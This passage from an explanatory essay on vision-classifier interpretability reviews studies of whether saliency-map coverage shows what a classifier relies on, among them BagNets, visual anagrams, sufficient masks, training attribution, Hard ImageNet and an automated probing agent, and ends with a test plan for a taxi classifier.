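Here e is the evidence from one square and n is the number of squares. This is classifier D with many small squares instead of four parts. An average does not depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the squares does not change the score. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of only five loose wheels would count as better evidence for "bike" than a normal photo of a bicycle.

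BagNets are nevertheless fairly accurate. With squares 33 pixels wide, the correct ImageNet label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels for 87.6% of photos. With squares 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet.

BagNets also provide an exact saliency map, because each square's evidence is a known term in the score. Brendel and Bethge show these maps for ten randomly chosen photos. Most of the evidence lies around the object, often on an animal's eyes or legs, and the forest behind a deer contributes very little. This is the clearest counterexample to the third premise from a real network. The maps are faithful and lie mostly on the object, yet the network cannot use any arrangement that spans more than 33 pixels. But the maps were judged by eye, without coverage scores, and for some classes the evidence is elsewhere. For the tench, a large fish, it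 often comes from the fingers of the person holding the fish.

Some ordinary networks behave similarly, although they are not restricted in this way. Brendel and Bethge used a texture program that scrambles a photo while roughly preserving its local features. Scrambling lowered VGG-16's accuracy only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the scrambled pictures are hard for people to recognise. The program matches average statistics of a network's hidden features, which probably favours VGG-16, and it does not work well with ResNets or DenseNets.

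They also tested whether evidence from separate places adds up. They hid many separated squares at once, then each square alone, and compared the joint drop in the score with the sum of the individual drops. The joint drop equals the sum for a BagNet if the squares are far enough apart. The two were also close for VGG-16 when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks showed stronger interactions between squares.

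This test hides only about a quarter of the photo, so it can miss some interactions. B would pass it, because hiding one, two or three of the parts, together or separately, does not lower B's score. A network with many spare cues could therefore seem to add up its evidence when it does not.

### Pictures made from the same pieces

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested the effect of arrangement by rearranging pieces of a picture. They used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures, covering nine animals. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, but the pieces form a different animal in each, such as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other.

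The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly. A network that ignored the arrangement completely would give both pictures the same label, so it could never get both right. Random guessing would succeed for 1 pair in 81, or 1.2%. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks, including these:

| Network | Training | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
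| BagNets | Labels | 1% to 6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Photos without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Photos with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Photos with text | 77.8% |

The best networks, which also included SigLIP2, came close to the score of people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP ViT-B/16 are transformers of the same type and size, with similar ImageNet accuracies (76.4% and 75.0%). But SigLIP ViT-B/16, which was trained with text, got both animals right in 56 of the 72 pairs, while ViT-B/16, which was trained only on labels, did so in 17. Earlier methods for making networks prefer shape to texture barely changed the configural score.

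Moving the pieces also changes the edges where they meet, and a network might recognise the animals from those edges alone. This is unlikely, because BagNets can detect details that cross an edge and still scored close to chance. Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches each patch in a middle layer of DINOv2 could draw information from. The score fell sharply when it could use only patches up to one or two steps away, but hardly changed when it could use only more distant ones.

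The pictures imitate paintings in black paint on a grey background, and a ResNet-50 may score low partly because it cannot recognise animals in that style. A low score therefore does not prove that a network ignores arrangement in photographs. A high score shows that a network can use arrangement when the pieces alone are not enough, but the same network may still recognise an ordinary taxi from the roof sign, because the sign is enough to identify it.

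Some results are more favourable to coverage. Across the 86 networks, the configural score correlated at 0.76 with a measure of how much a network relies on the foreground instead of the background. High coverage on the object could therefore be weak evidence that a network is sensitive to arrangement, although the study compared whole networks and did not use coverage scores. Doshi and colleagues also show that rearranging DINOv2's saliency map for one picture in a pair does not produce its map for the other. So the same piece can have different saliency in the two arrangements, which a coverage score for a single photo would not show.

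Newer models that answer questions about images in words can also distinguish arrangements of the same parts, at least in simple pictures. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) describes a search for a T among Ls, letters made of the same two strokes. Claude was right at every number of letters tested, and GPT-5.5's accuracy fell only to 96% with 32 letters. These results are weak evidence about a ResNet-50 that labels photographs. Accuracy is not a reliable sign of human-like grouping in newer models either. Athreya (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models with people on four tasks, such as recognising silhouettes, and several commercial models agreed with people much less than their benchmark accuracy would suggest.

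### Masks that are sufficient or complete

A defender of coverage could accept all this and blame the type of map. Shapley values divide credit among the parts, whereas a mask of the smallest sufficient region has a more definite meaning. If that mask covered the entire taxi, it would rule out B and C, since B needs one part and C needs two. Only A and D need all four parts for a score of 1.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, developed a method of this kind, named SEAMS, that works on existing networks. It gradually adjusts a mask to minimise

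(output for the masked photo − original output)² + λ × (mask budget)

The budget limits how much of the photo stays visible, and λ sets the penalty for a larger mask. A mixture of a blurred copy and a distorted copy of the photo fills the rest. In a separate test on two transformers, only the top 10% of pixels were kept, and the others were filled with estimates based on their surroundings. The average probability of the class was still 74.2% for one network and 76.3% for the other, compared with 56.4% and 58.9% for the best competing method.

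SEAMS therefore helps test whether a network uses the parts together, but its results are evidence against these two networks relying on the whole object. If a tenth of the pixels preserves most of the class probability, the output usually doesn't need the whole object. A larger mask would be less conclusive, because the search might have missed a smaller one.

The masks are also not unique. When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the search on the same network from different random starts, the masks had an average IoU of about 0.6 with each other. The average between masks from a transformer and a ConvNeXt was 0.13. The researchers warn against reading the masks as importance maps and note that a mask is sufficient only in combination with whatever fills the rest of the photo. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) reports that a much smaller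 part of an image was sufficient for Swin-T and ResNet50 than for MobileNet, a small convolutional network.

A sufficient mask can leave out parts that the classifier would also accept. Zhang, Lee and Wang (2024), in *Comprehensive Attribution*, address this with COMET, which requires a mask to be complete as well. In their sense, a mask is complete if the pixels outside it contain no information about the label. COMET trains three networks. A selector chooses the pixels, a predictor classifies the photo from those pixels, and a detector, trained beforehand on complete photos, tries to classify the photo from the rest. The selector minimises

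loss = predictor's loss − a × detector's loss + penalty for a large mask

where a sets the importance of completeness. The selector thus does best when the predictor succeeds and the detector fails.

Zhang and colleagues tested COMET on computer-drawn plants in which only the colour of the flower or the stem identifies the class. Its masks matched the identifying part with an average IoU of 72.5% over all cut-offs, compared with 39.2% for the next best method and 15.7% for Grad-CAM. The masks left out the rest of the plant, so a complete mask does not simply outline the object. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, COMET was 94.3% accurate, but removing the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency reduced its accuracy to 10.6%, about the level of guessing.

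That drop is strong evidence that the predictor depends on the pixels its map highlights. The drop could mean that the predictor needs many parts together, as A does, or that it relies on something small within the top 5%. COMET cannot explain an existing classifier, because it trains its own predictor. Its detector is a separate network, so completeness depends on what the detector can recognise, which may differ from what the predictor uses.

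The four taxi classifiers show another problem with requiring completeness. The table gives the size of the smallest mask that satisfies each requirement, assuming the detector follows the same rule as the classifier.

| Classifier | Sufficient: visible parts alone score 1 | Removing them lowers the score to 0 | Sufficient and complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needs all four | 4 parts | 1 part | 4 parts |
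| B needs any one | 1 part | 4 parts | 4 parts |
| C needs at least two | 2 parts | 3 parts | 3 parts |
| D averages the parts | 4 parts | 4 parts | 4 parts |

A mask that is both sufficient and complete covers the whole taxi for A, B and D, so its coverage cannot distinguish a classifier that needs every part from one that needs any single part. The two sizes in the middle columns are more useful, because each classifier has a different pair. But they would be the same for D and the stricter version of D that also requires the parts to be in their usual places, because a mask hides parts without moving them.

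## How coverage compares with edited images and with accuracy on new data

A saliency map describes how a classifier responds to one photo. The fourth premise of the argument from coverage is that the classifier uses the same features in untested photos. That premise can be false even if every map is faithful, because a map can highlight only what is in its own photo.

Take a taxi classifier that uses the car by day and the glow of shop windows by night. Let c be the strength of the evidence from the car and g the strength of the glow, each between 0 and 1:

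score = the larger of c and g

In a daylight photo of a taxi, c is 1 and g is 0. The score depends only on the car, so a faithful map covers only the car. A night photo of the same street with no taxi also gets a score of 1, but the daylight maps don't show this.

Testing more photos helps only if some of them contain the cue. If a share f of the available photos contain it, the probability that n photos chosen at random all lack it is

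(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the photos contain the cue, a sample of 50 photos has a 61% chance of missing it, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. If the cue appears only at night and nobody took photos at night, every sample will miss it, whatever its size.

### A cue that is missing from the photo

Bacha and George (2025) created such a case in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photos of sheep. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square, so it often labelled sheep as cows in the test photos, which had no squares.

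When Bacha and George applied Grad-CAM to one of these mistakes, the map mainly highlighted the sheep. The map's saliency coverage would probably be high, even though the classifier made the mistake because a red square was missing. They show only one such map, so we know that this can happen but not how often.

To find the square, they looked at the training photos instead. For each training photo, they calculated how similar its effect on the network was to that of the test photo:

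similarity = cos(∇L(test photo), ∇L(training photo))

Here L is the loss for a photo, ∇L is the list of its derivatives with respect to the network's adjustable numbers, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the training photo's list and the test photo's. If this similarity is positive, a small training step on the training photo would also lower the loss on the test photo. Bacha and George then made a saliency map of the training photo by calculating how the similarity would change with each of its pixels. The most influential training photos showed sheep with red squares, and the map they present highlights the square.

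In a test of the method on CIFAR-10, one training step on a photo with only its most salient 10% of pixels kept reduced the loss on the related test photo by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when a random 10% were kept.

In another experiment, Bacha and George trained networks on photos of dogs, ships and cars, adding a coloured patch to some of the dog photos. They trained a separate network for each of 17 proportions of patched dog photos, from 0% to 100%. As the proportion rose, the networks soon began to label patched ships as dogs. But they continued to recognise dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had one. Over much of that range, a researcher who had only ordinary photos of dogs would see correct predictions and have no reason to suspect that the patch influenced the network.

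This method requires the training photos, which someone who downloaded a finished classifier may not have. It also requires a person to look at the maps and recognise the patch as a shortcut.

### Better accuracy without better coverage

If high coverage showed what a classifier had learned, classifiers with higher coverage should perform better when a shortcut stops working. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using networks they trained to ignore everything outside a mask. They write that they began by assuming saliency maps could reveal a badly trained network, but found evidence against this.

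In their first task, which was artificial, a ResNet-18 had to classify images by whether they contained one cross or two. Each image also had a small box in a bottom corner. In the training images, the box was on the left if there was one cross and on the right if there were two. In the test images, this was reversed.

The other two tasks used chest X-rays. One was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two imaging centres. One centre supplied 90% of the training patients with enlarged hearts but only 10% of those in the test set. The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the researchers reversed the link between the illness and the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

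Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training with five methods that use masks:

- **Masked** training shuffles the pixels outside the mask.
- **ActDiff** adds a penalty if the network's hidden values differ between the full image and the masked one: loss = cross-entropy + λ|h(full) − h(masked)|.
- **Adversarial** training uses a second network that tries to tell from the hidden values whether the image was masked, and trains the first network to prevent this.
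- **GradMask** and **RRR** ("right for the right reasons") penalise input gradients outside the mask in slightly different ways.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random patient with the illness a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the network tends to score patients without the illness higher. For IoU, they made the salient set the same size as the mask. The table gives averages over ten training runs on the X-rays, and its IoU values are for Integrated Gradients maps.

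| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and IoU, but masked training gave the highest AUC with only a small rise in IoU. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff had the best AUC and the worst IoU. GradMask tied for the best IoU, but its AUC was no better than chance.

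The results for coverage were more favourable on the artificial task, where networks with higher IoU also tended to have higher AUC. The ordinary network relied entirely on the box and had an AUC of 0. The networks with masked training were an exception to the trend, since they performed well on the reversed boxes even though their maps still highlighted the box.

Viviano and colleagues "doubt the validity" of using saliency maps to diagnose this kind of failure. Their pneumonia results are weaker evidence about high coverage than this conclusion suggests, because none of the networks had high coverage. When the salient set and the mask are the same size, SC is 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.08 means that about 85% of the salient pixels were outside the boxes around the pneumonia. The table does not show how a network with an SC of 0.9 would have done. On the heart task, the mask was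 a circle that excluded the edges of the X-ray, so even a perfect IoU would not have meant that the network used the heart.

The results show that a change in coverage does not reliably predict a change in performance on new data. Viviano and colleagues suggest two reasons. A filter that learns a pattern inside the mask can respond to similar patterns outside it, and a mask cannot remove a misleading cue that lies inside it. The direction from which an X-ray is taken changes how the lungs look as well as the shoulders, so some of the cue was probably inside the boxes. The researchers also caution that their medical datasets were small and that the training and test images differed greatly.

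Training with masks could lower the AUC when there was no shortcut to avoid. On a version of the heart task in which the two centres supplied equal shares of both groups, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.93 and ActDiff only 0.63. GradMask raised the IoU from 0.42 to 0.48, but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94.

### Noise on the object and noise around it

Accuracy on new data combines the effects of everything that has changed, while editing photos lets a researcher change one region at a time. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) used such edits in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* to test whether coverage shows how much a network relies on the object. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photos in ten classes, with outlines of each object and of attributes such as wings and wheels.

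They added random noise either to the object or to the background and measured accuracy in each case. Networks differ in how well they tolerate any noise, so the researchers defined a measure that takes this into account:

relative foreground sensitivity = (b − a) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m))

Here a is the accuracy with noise on the object, b is the accuracy with noise on the background, and m is the average of the two. The sensitivity is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The divisor is the largest possible gap between a and b for that average accuracy. If accuracy is 60% with a noisy object and 80% with a noisy background, the sensitivity is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A more robust network with accuracies of 85% and 95% has a smaller gap, but its sensitivity is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5.

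Moayeri and colleagues compared ResNets and transformers trained in different ways. All were more than 90% accurate on clean photos. Their foreground sensitivity varied widely, but the average IoU between their Grad-CAM maps and the object outlines was similar across models. The researchers concluded that saliency maps "may give an incomplete picture of model sensitivity".

Some networks ranked differently on the two measures. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest foreground sensitivity, and DeiTs had much lower sensitivity than ordinary vision transformers (ViTs). But the appendix to *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* describes coverage as high for the adversarially trained ResNets and the DeiTs, and generally lower for the ViTs. Someone choosing by coverage could therefore prefer a DeiT to a ViT even though background noise harms the DeiT relatively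 more. None of the five measures in the appendix, which include the in-object share and a form of recall, clearly separated the networks. CLIP's transformers had both consistently low coverage and reduced foreground sensitivity.

Coverage was more useful for comparing classes than for comparing networks. It varied much more between classes than between networks, and the photos with the lowest coverage revealed cues such as water for ships and twigs or feeders for birds. For ships and birds, noise in the background also often did more damage than noise on the object. This supports using low coverage to find classes that need checking, as Szandała and Maciejewski did, but not using it to choose between networks.

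Noise does not measure reliance perfectly either. It can lower accuracy by creating patterns that count towards another label, even if the network never used the original background. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR, a network that had learned without labels, lost the most accuracy. They also had the lowest foreground sensitivity. Because two different edits gave results that agree, it is less likely that the noise itself caused them.

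Replacing the background with grey tests whether the network can recognize an object without its usual scene. Testing whether a misleading scene overrides the object requires inserting a different real background. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) did this with ImageNet-9, a dataset that swaps backgrounds between classes. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022), which studies objects with strong background cues, calls this approach insightful but warns that simple tasks and unnatural images may limit its practical value.

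### Networks that name an object after it has gone

For Salient ImageNet, people inspected five hidden units for each class. *Hard ImageNet* covers 15 classes for which all five units responded to spurious features, including skis, seat belts, hockey pucks and space bars. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi collected outlines of these objects in 19,097 training photos and 750 test photos. They removed the objects from the test photos by greying out the object, greying out its bounding box, or filling the box with a piece of the neighbouring background.

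A DeiT choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet labels still gave more than half of the photos their original label after each method of removing the object. The surroundings were therefore often enough to produce the label, but this does not show that the network ignores the object when it is present.

The researchers also trained new final layers to choose among the 15 classes. They compared ordinary training with core risk minimisation (CoRM), balancing, and the two combined. CoRM adds noise outside the object in about half of the training photos and penalises input gradients there. Balancing uses equal numbers of photos with strong and weak spurious cues. In the table, "object replaced" means that neighbouring background fills the box, and foreground sensitivity is measured at the lower of two noise levels.

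| Network and training | Accuracy, original photos | Accuracy, object replaced | Foreground sensitivity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, ordinary | 96.8% | 81.2% | −0.19 | 20.9% |
| DeiT, CoRM | 96.4% | 80.8% | 0.02 | 21.6% |
| DeiT, balanced | 96.7% | 77.9% | −0.20 | 21.6% |
| DeiT, both | 96.5% | 77.8% | −0.10 | 22.0% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 94.3% | 67.4% | −0.18 | 18.4% |
| ResNet-50, CoRM | 92.9% | 68.3% | −0.08 | 20.4% |
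| ResNet-50, balanced | 94.4% | 66.7% | −0.27 | 18.4% |
| ResNet-50, both | 91.3% | 63.9% | −0.23 | 20.4% |

The low IoU of every network fits the other evidence, since the networks often did not need the object, and noise in the background usually hurt performance more than noise on the object. Coverage was also lower for the *Hard ImageNet* classes than for those in RIVAL10. Some of that difference may arise because objects in *Hard ImageNet* are smaller and less central, which makes a high IoU harder to achieve whatever the network uses.

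But a higher IoU did not mean that a network relied more on the object. With ordinary training, the DeiT had a higher IoU than the ResNet-50 and also more often gave the original label after the object was removed. CoRM raised the ResNet-50's IoU by 2 points, but its accuracy without the object also rose by nearly 1 point, or about 7 of the 750 photos. Balancing left the ResNet-50's IoU unchanged, slightly lowered its accuracy without the object and worsened its foreground sensitivity.

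Moayeri, Singla and Feizi conclude that the two methods can considerably reduce reliance on spurious features. The DeiT results support this better than the ResNet-50 results. Using both methods widened the DeiT's accuracy gap between original and edited photos from 16 to 19 points. The ResNet-50's gap stayed at about 27 points because its accuracy on the original photos fell too. The researchers retrained only the final layer, so the network could reweight existing features but not learn new ones. Training the whole network might have had a larger effect.

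The edited photos also have problems. Greying out only the object leaves its silhouette, and the DeiT's accuracy was higher with the silhouette (84.2%) than with a grey box (80.5%). A box can also reveal the shape of a long, thin object such as a ski. A network with only 15 labels has to assign one of them to a snowy slope, and "ski" is a sensible choice. The test with 1,000 labels reduces this last problem.

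Moayeri, Singla and Feizi ranked the unedited photos in each class by how strongly they activated the spurious hidden units. A standard ResNet-50 was much less accurate on photos with weak spurious cues, such as those of snorkels without people or water. These photos may be harder for other reasons too, but grey boxes or visible cuts cannot explain the result.

### An agent that designs its own edits

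In all of these tests, a researcher decided what to change. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automated that decision with SAIA, a program built around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA proposes a feature that a classifier might rely on, generates or edits images to test the idea, and checks the classifier's scores.

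SAIA tests its conclusions on new images. For example, to test whether a taxi classifier gives higher scores to taxis in the rain, a language model writes descriptions of ten taxis in the rain and ten in dry weather, and an image generator turns them into pictures. If the scores for the two groups don't differ enough, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts another round. It usually stops after two to four rounds. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

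To measure how well this works, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known preferences. Each one combines an object detector with a separate check for an attribute. A classifier that prefers birds on beaches, for example, gives a low score if the detector finds no bird, the detector's full score if it finds a bird on a beach, and a score reduced by an amount the researchers set if it finds a bird elsewhere. The 18 kinds of preference include colour, material, background and the age or gender of people in the picture.

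Coverage would be a poor way to find some of these preferences, such as a bus detector's preference for red buses, because the cue is on the object. But Li and colleagues did not compare SAIA with a saliency method, so the benchmark does not measure how much better SAIA would do.

The researchers compared SAIA with three simpler methods, including an agent that did not check its conclusions. Another language model judged which description was closer to the truth. When a classifier had a strong preference, the judge chose SAIA's description about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. SAIA also predicted the classifiers' scores better than the other methods did. SAIA was less successful with preferences that run against common associations, such as an apron detector that responds more to men. The researchers suspect that the associations in SAIA's own language model are the cause.

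Li and colleagues built ten more classifiers with two preferences each. Five gave a full score only to objects with both attributes, such as wooden benches on beaches, and SAIA identified both attributes in four of them. The other five gave a full score if either attribute was present, and SAIA identified both in only one. They think SAIA stopped looking after it found the first attribute. The same could happen with an any-part taxi classifier if an agent found the roof sign and never tried the lettering. Five classifiers of each kind are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and agents built on newer language models might do better.

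These classifiers are also simpler than trained networks, because each preference is a separate check that someone added. On real networks, SAIA found that CLIP gave higher scores to teachers in classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, gave higher scores to pedestrians at crosswalks. Nobody knows all the cues these networks use, so nobody can say what SAIA missed. Generated pictures can also change several things at once. A picture of a teacher in a classroom may include children and a whiteboard, and either could have raised the score.

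### A test sequence for the taxi classifier

The table lists a sequence of tests for the taxi classifier, based on these experiments. Each test has a control, which helps separate the effect of the intended change from other effects. The right-hand column assumes that the score starts high and that the edits are convincing.

| Test | Control | Result | What it rules out for the tested photos |
|---|---|---|---|
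| Coverage | Random and central maps | SC and GTC well above both controls | Nothing by itself, but the street account becomes less likely |
| New background | The taxi pasted onto another shopping street | The score holds in a field | A need for the street |
| New colour | The taxi repainted in a similar yellow | The score holds when the taxi is blue | A need for yellow paint |
| Parts removed | An equal area of plain bodywork removed | The score holds without the roof sign | A need for the roof sign |
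| Parts rearranged | The taxi cut along the same lines and reassembled | The score falls much further than in the control | Accounts in which only the presence of the parts matters |
| New source | Unused photos from the old source | Accuracy holds where the usual cues are missing | A need for any cue that the new photos lack |

The researcher should measure coverage first because it takes the least work, and should include incorrect predictions as well as correct ones. The photos with the lowest scores deserve a close look and are the best candidates for a background swap. Some photos with high scores need the same swap, or the researcher will miss a classifier like the one with the red squares.

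Suppose the average score is 0.95 for the original photos, 0.88 for taxis pasted onto another shopping street and 0.55 for taxis pasted into a field. Pasting alone lowers the score by 0.07, so the best estimate of the field's effect is 0.88 − 0.55 = 0.33, rather than the full drop of 0.40. The street images are a useful control only if they look as realistic as the field images. For example, a taxi with evening shadows may look realistic on a street at dusk but not in a sunny field.

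The background test also needs a photo of the street without the taxi, to show whether the street alone is enough for the classifier to give the taxi label. The paint and sign tests need the same check, with a yellow private car and a plain van with a roof sign.

A recolouring program can accidentally remove other evidence. If the black lettering on the doors is hard to read against dark blue, the score may fall because of the lettering. Using several dark and light colours makes this easier to notice.

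Removing parts one at a time won't detect an any-part classifier, which needs only one part to recognize the object, so the researcher also has to remove combinations, as in the subset tests. But removing several parts can change the correct label. A yellow car without a sign, lettering or taxi plate may no longer be a taxi, so a lower taxi score may be correct. People can label the edited pictures without seeing the classifier's scores, and the researcher can exclude pictures on which they disagree.

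Some people would still call a taxi with rearranged parts a taxi, so the correct label for such an image is debatable. If the classifier's taxi score stays high, the classifier does not need the normal arrangement in these photos, and the claim that it learned the whole object is wrong.

Photos from a new source avoid the problems of editing, but they usually differ from the old ones in many ways at once. A fall in accuracy could come from black taxis, a different camera or worse weather. The researcher should therefore report results separately for each kind of photo. If the classifier recognises 95% of yellow taxis and 20% of black ones, it recognises 87.5% of all taxis in a city where 90% are yellow, and this average largely hides the failure on black taxis. In a city where half are yellow, it recognises 57.5%.

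The correlations in the training data must also not hold in the data from the new source. Viviano and colleagues could expose their networks' shortcuts because they reversed the link between illness and imaging centre. Even a large set of photos of yellow taxis on shopping streets in the next town would not show whether a classifier relied on the paint or the street.

Unlike planned edits, new photos can remove a cue that no researcher thought to test. If the taxis in the new city are a different model, a classifier that relied on the old model's radiator grille will fail. Success is less conclusive, because even a classifier with a 3% error rate in the new city would recognise all of 100 randomly chosen taxis there about 5% of the time.
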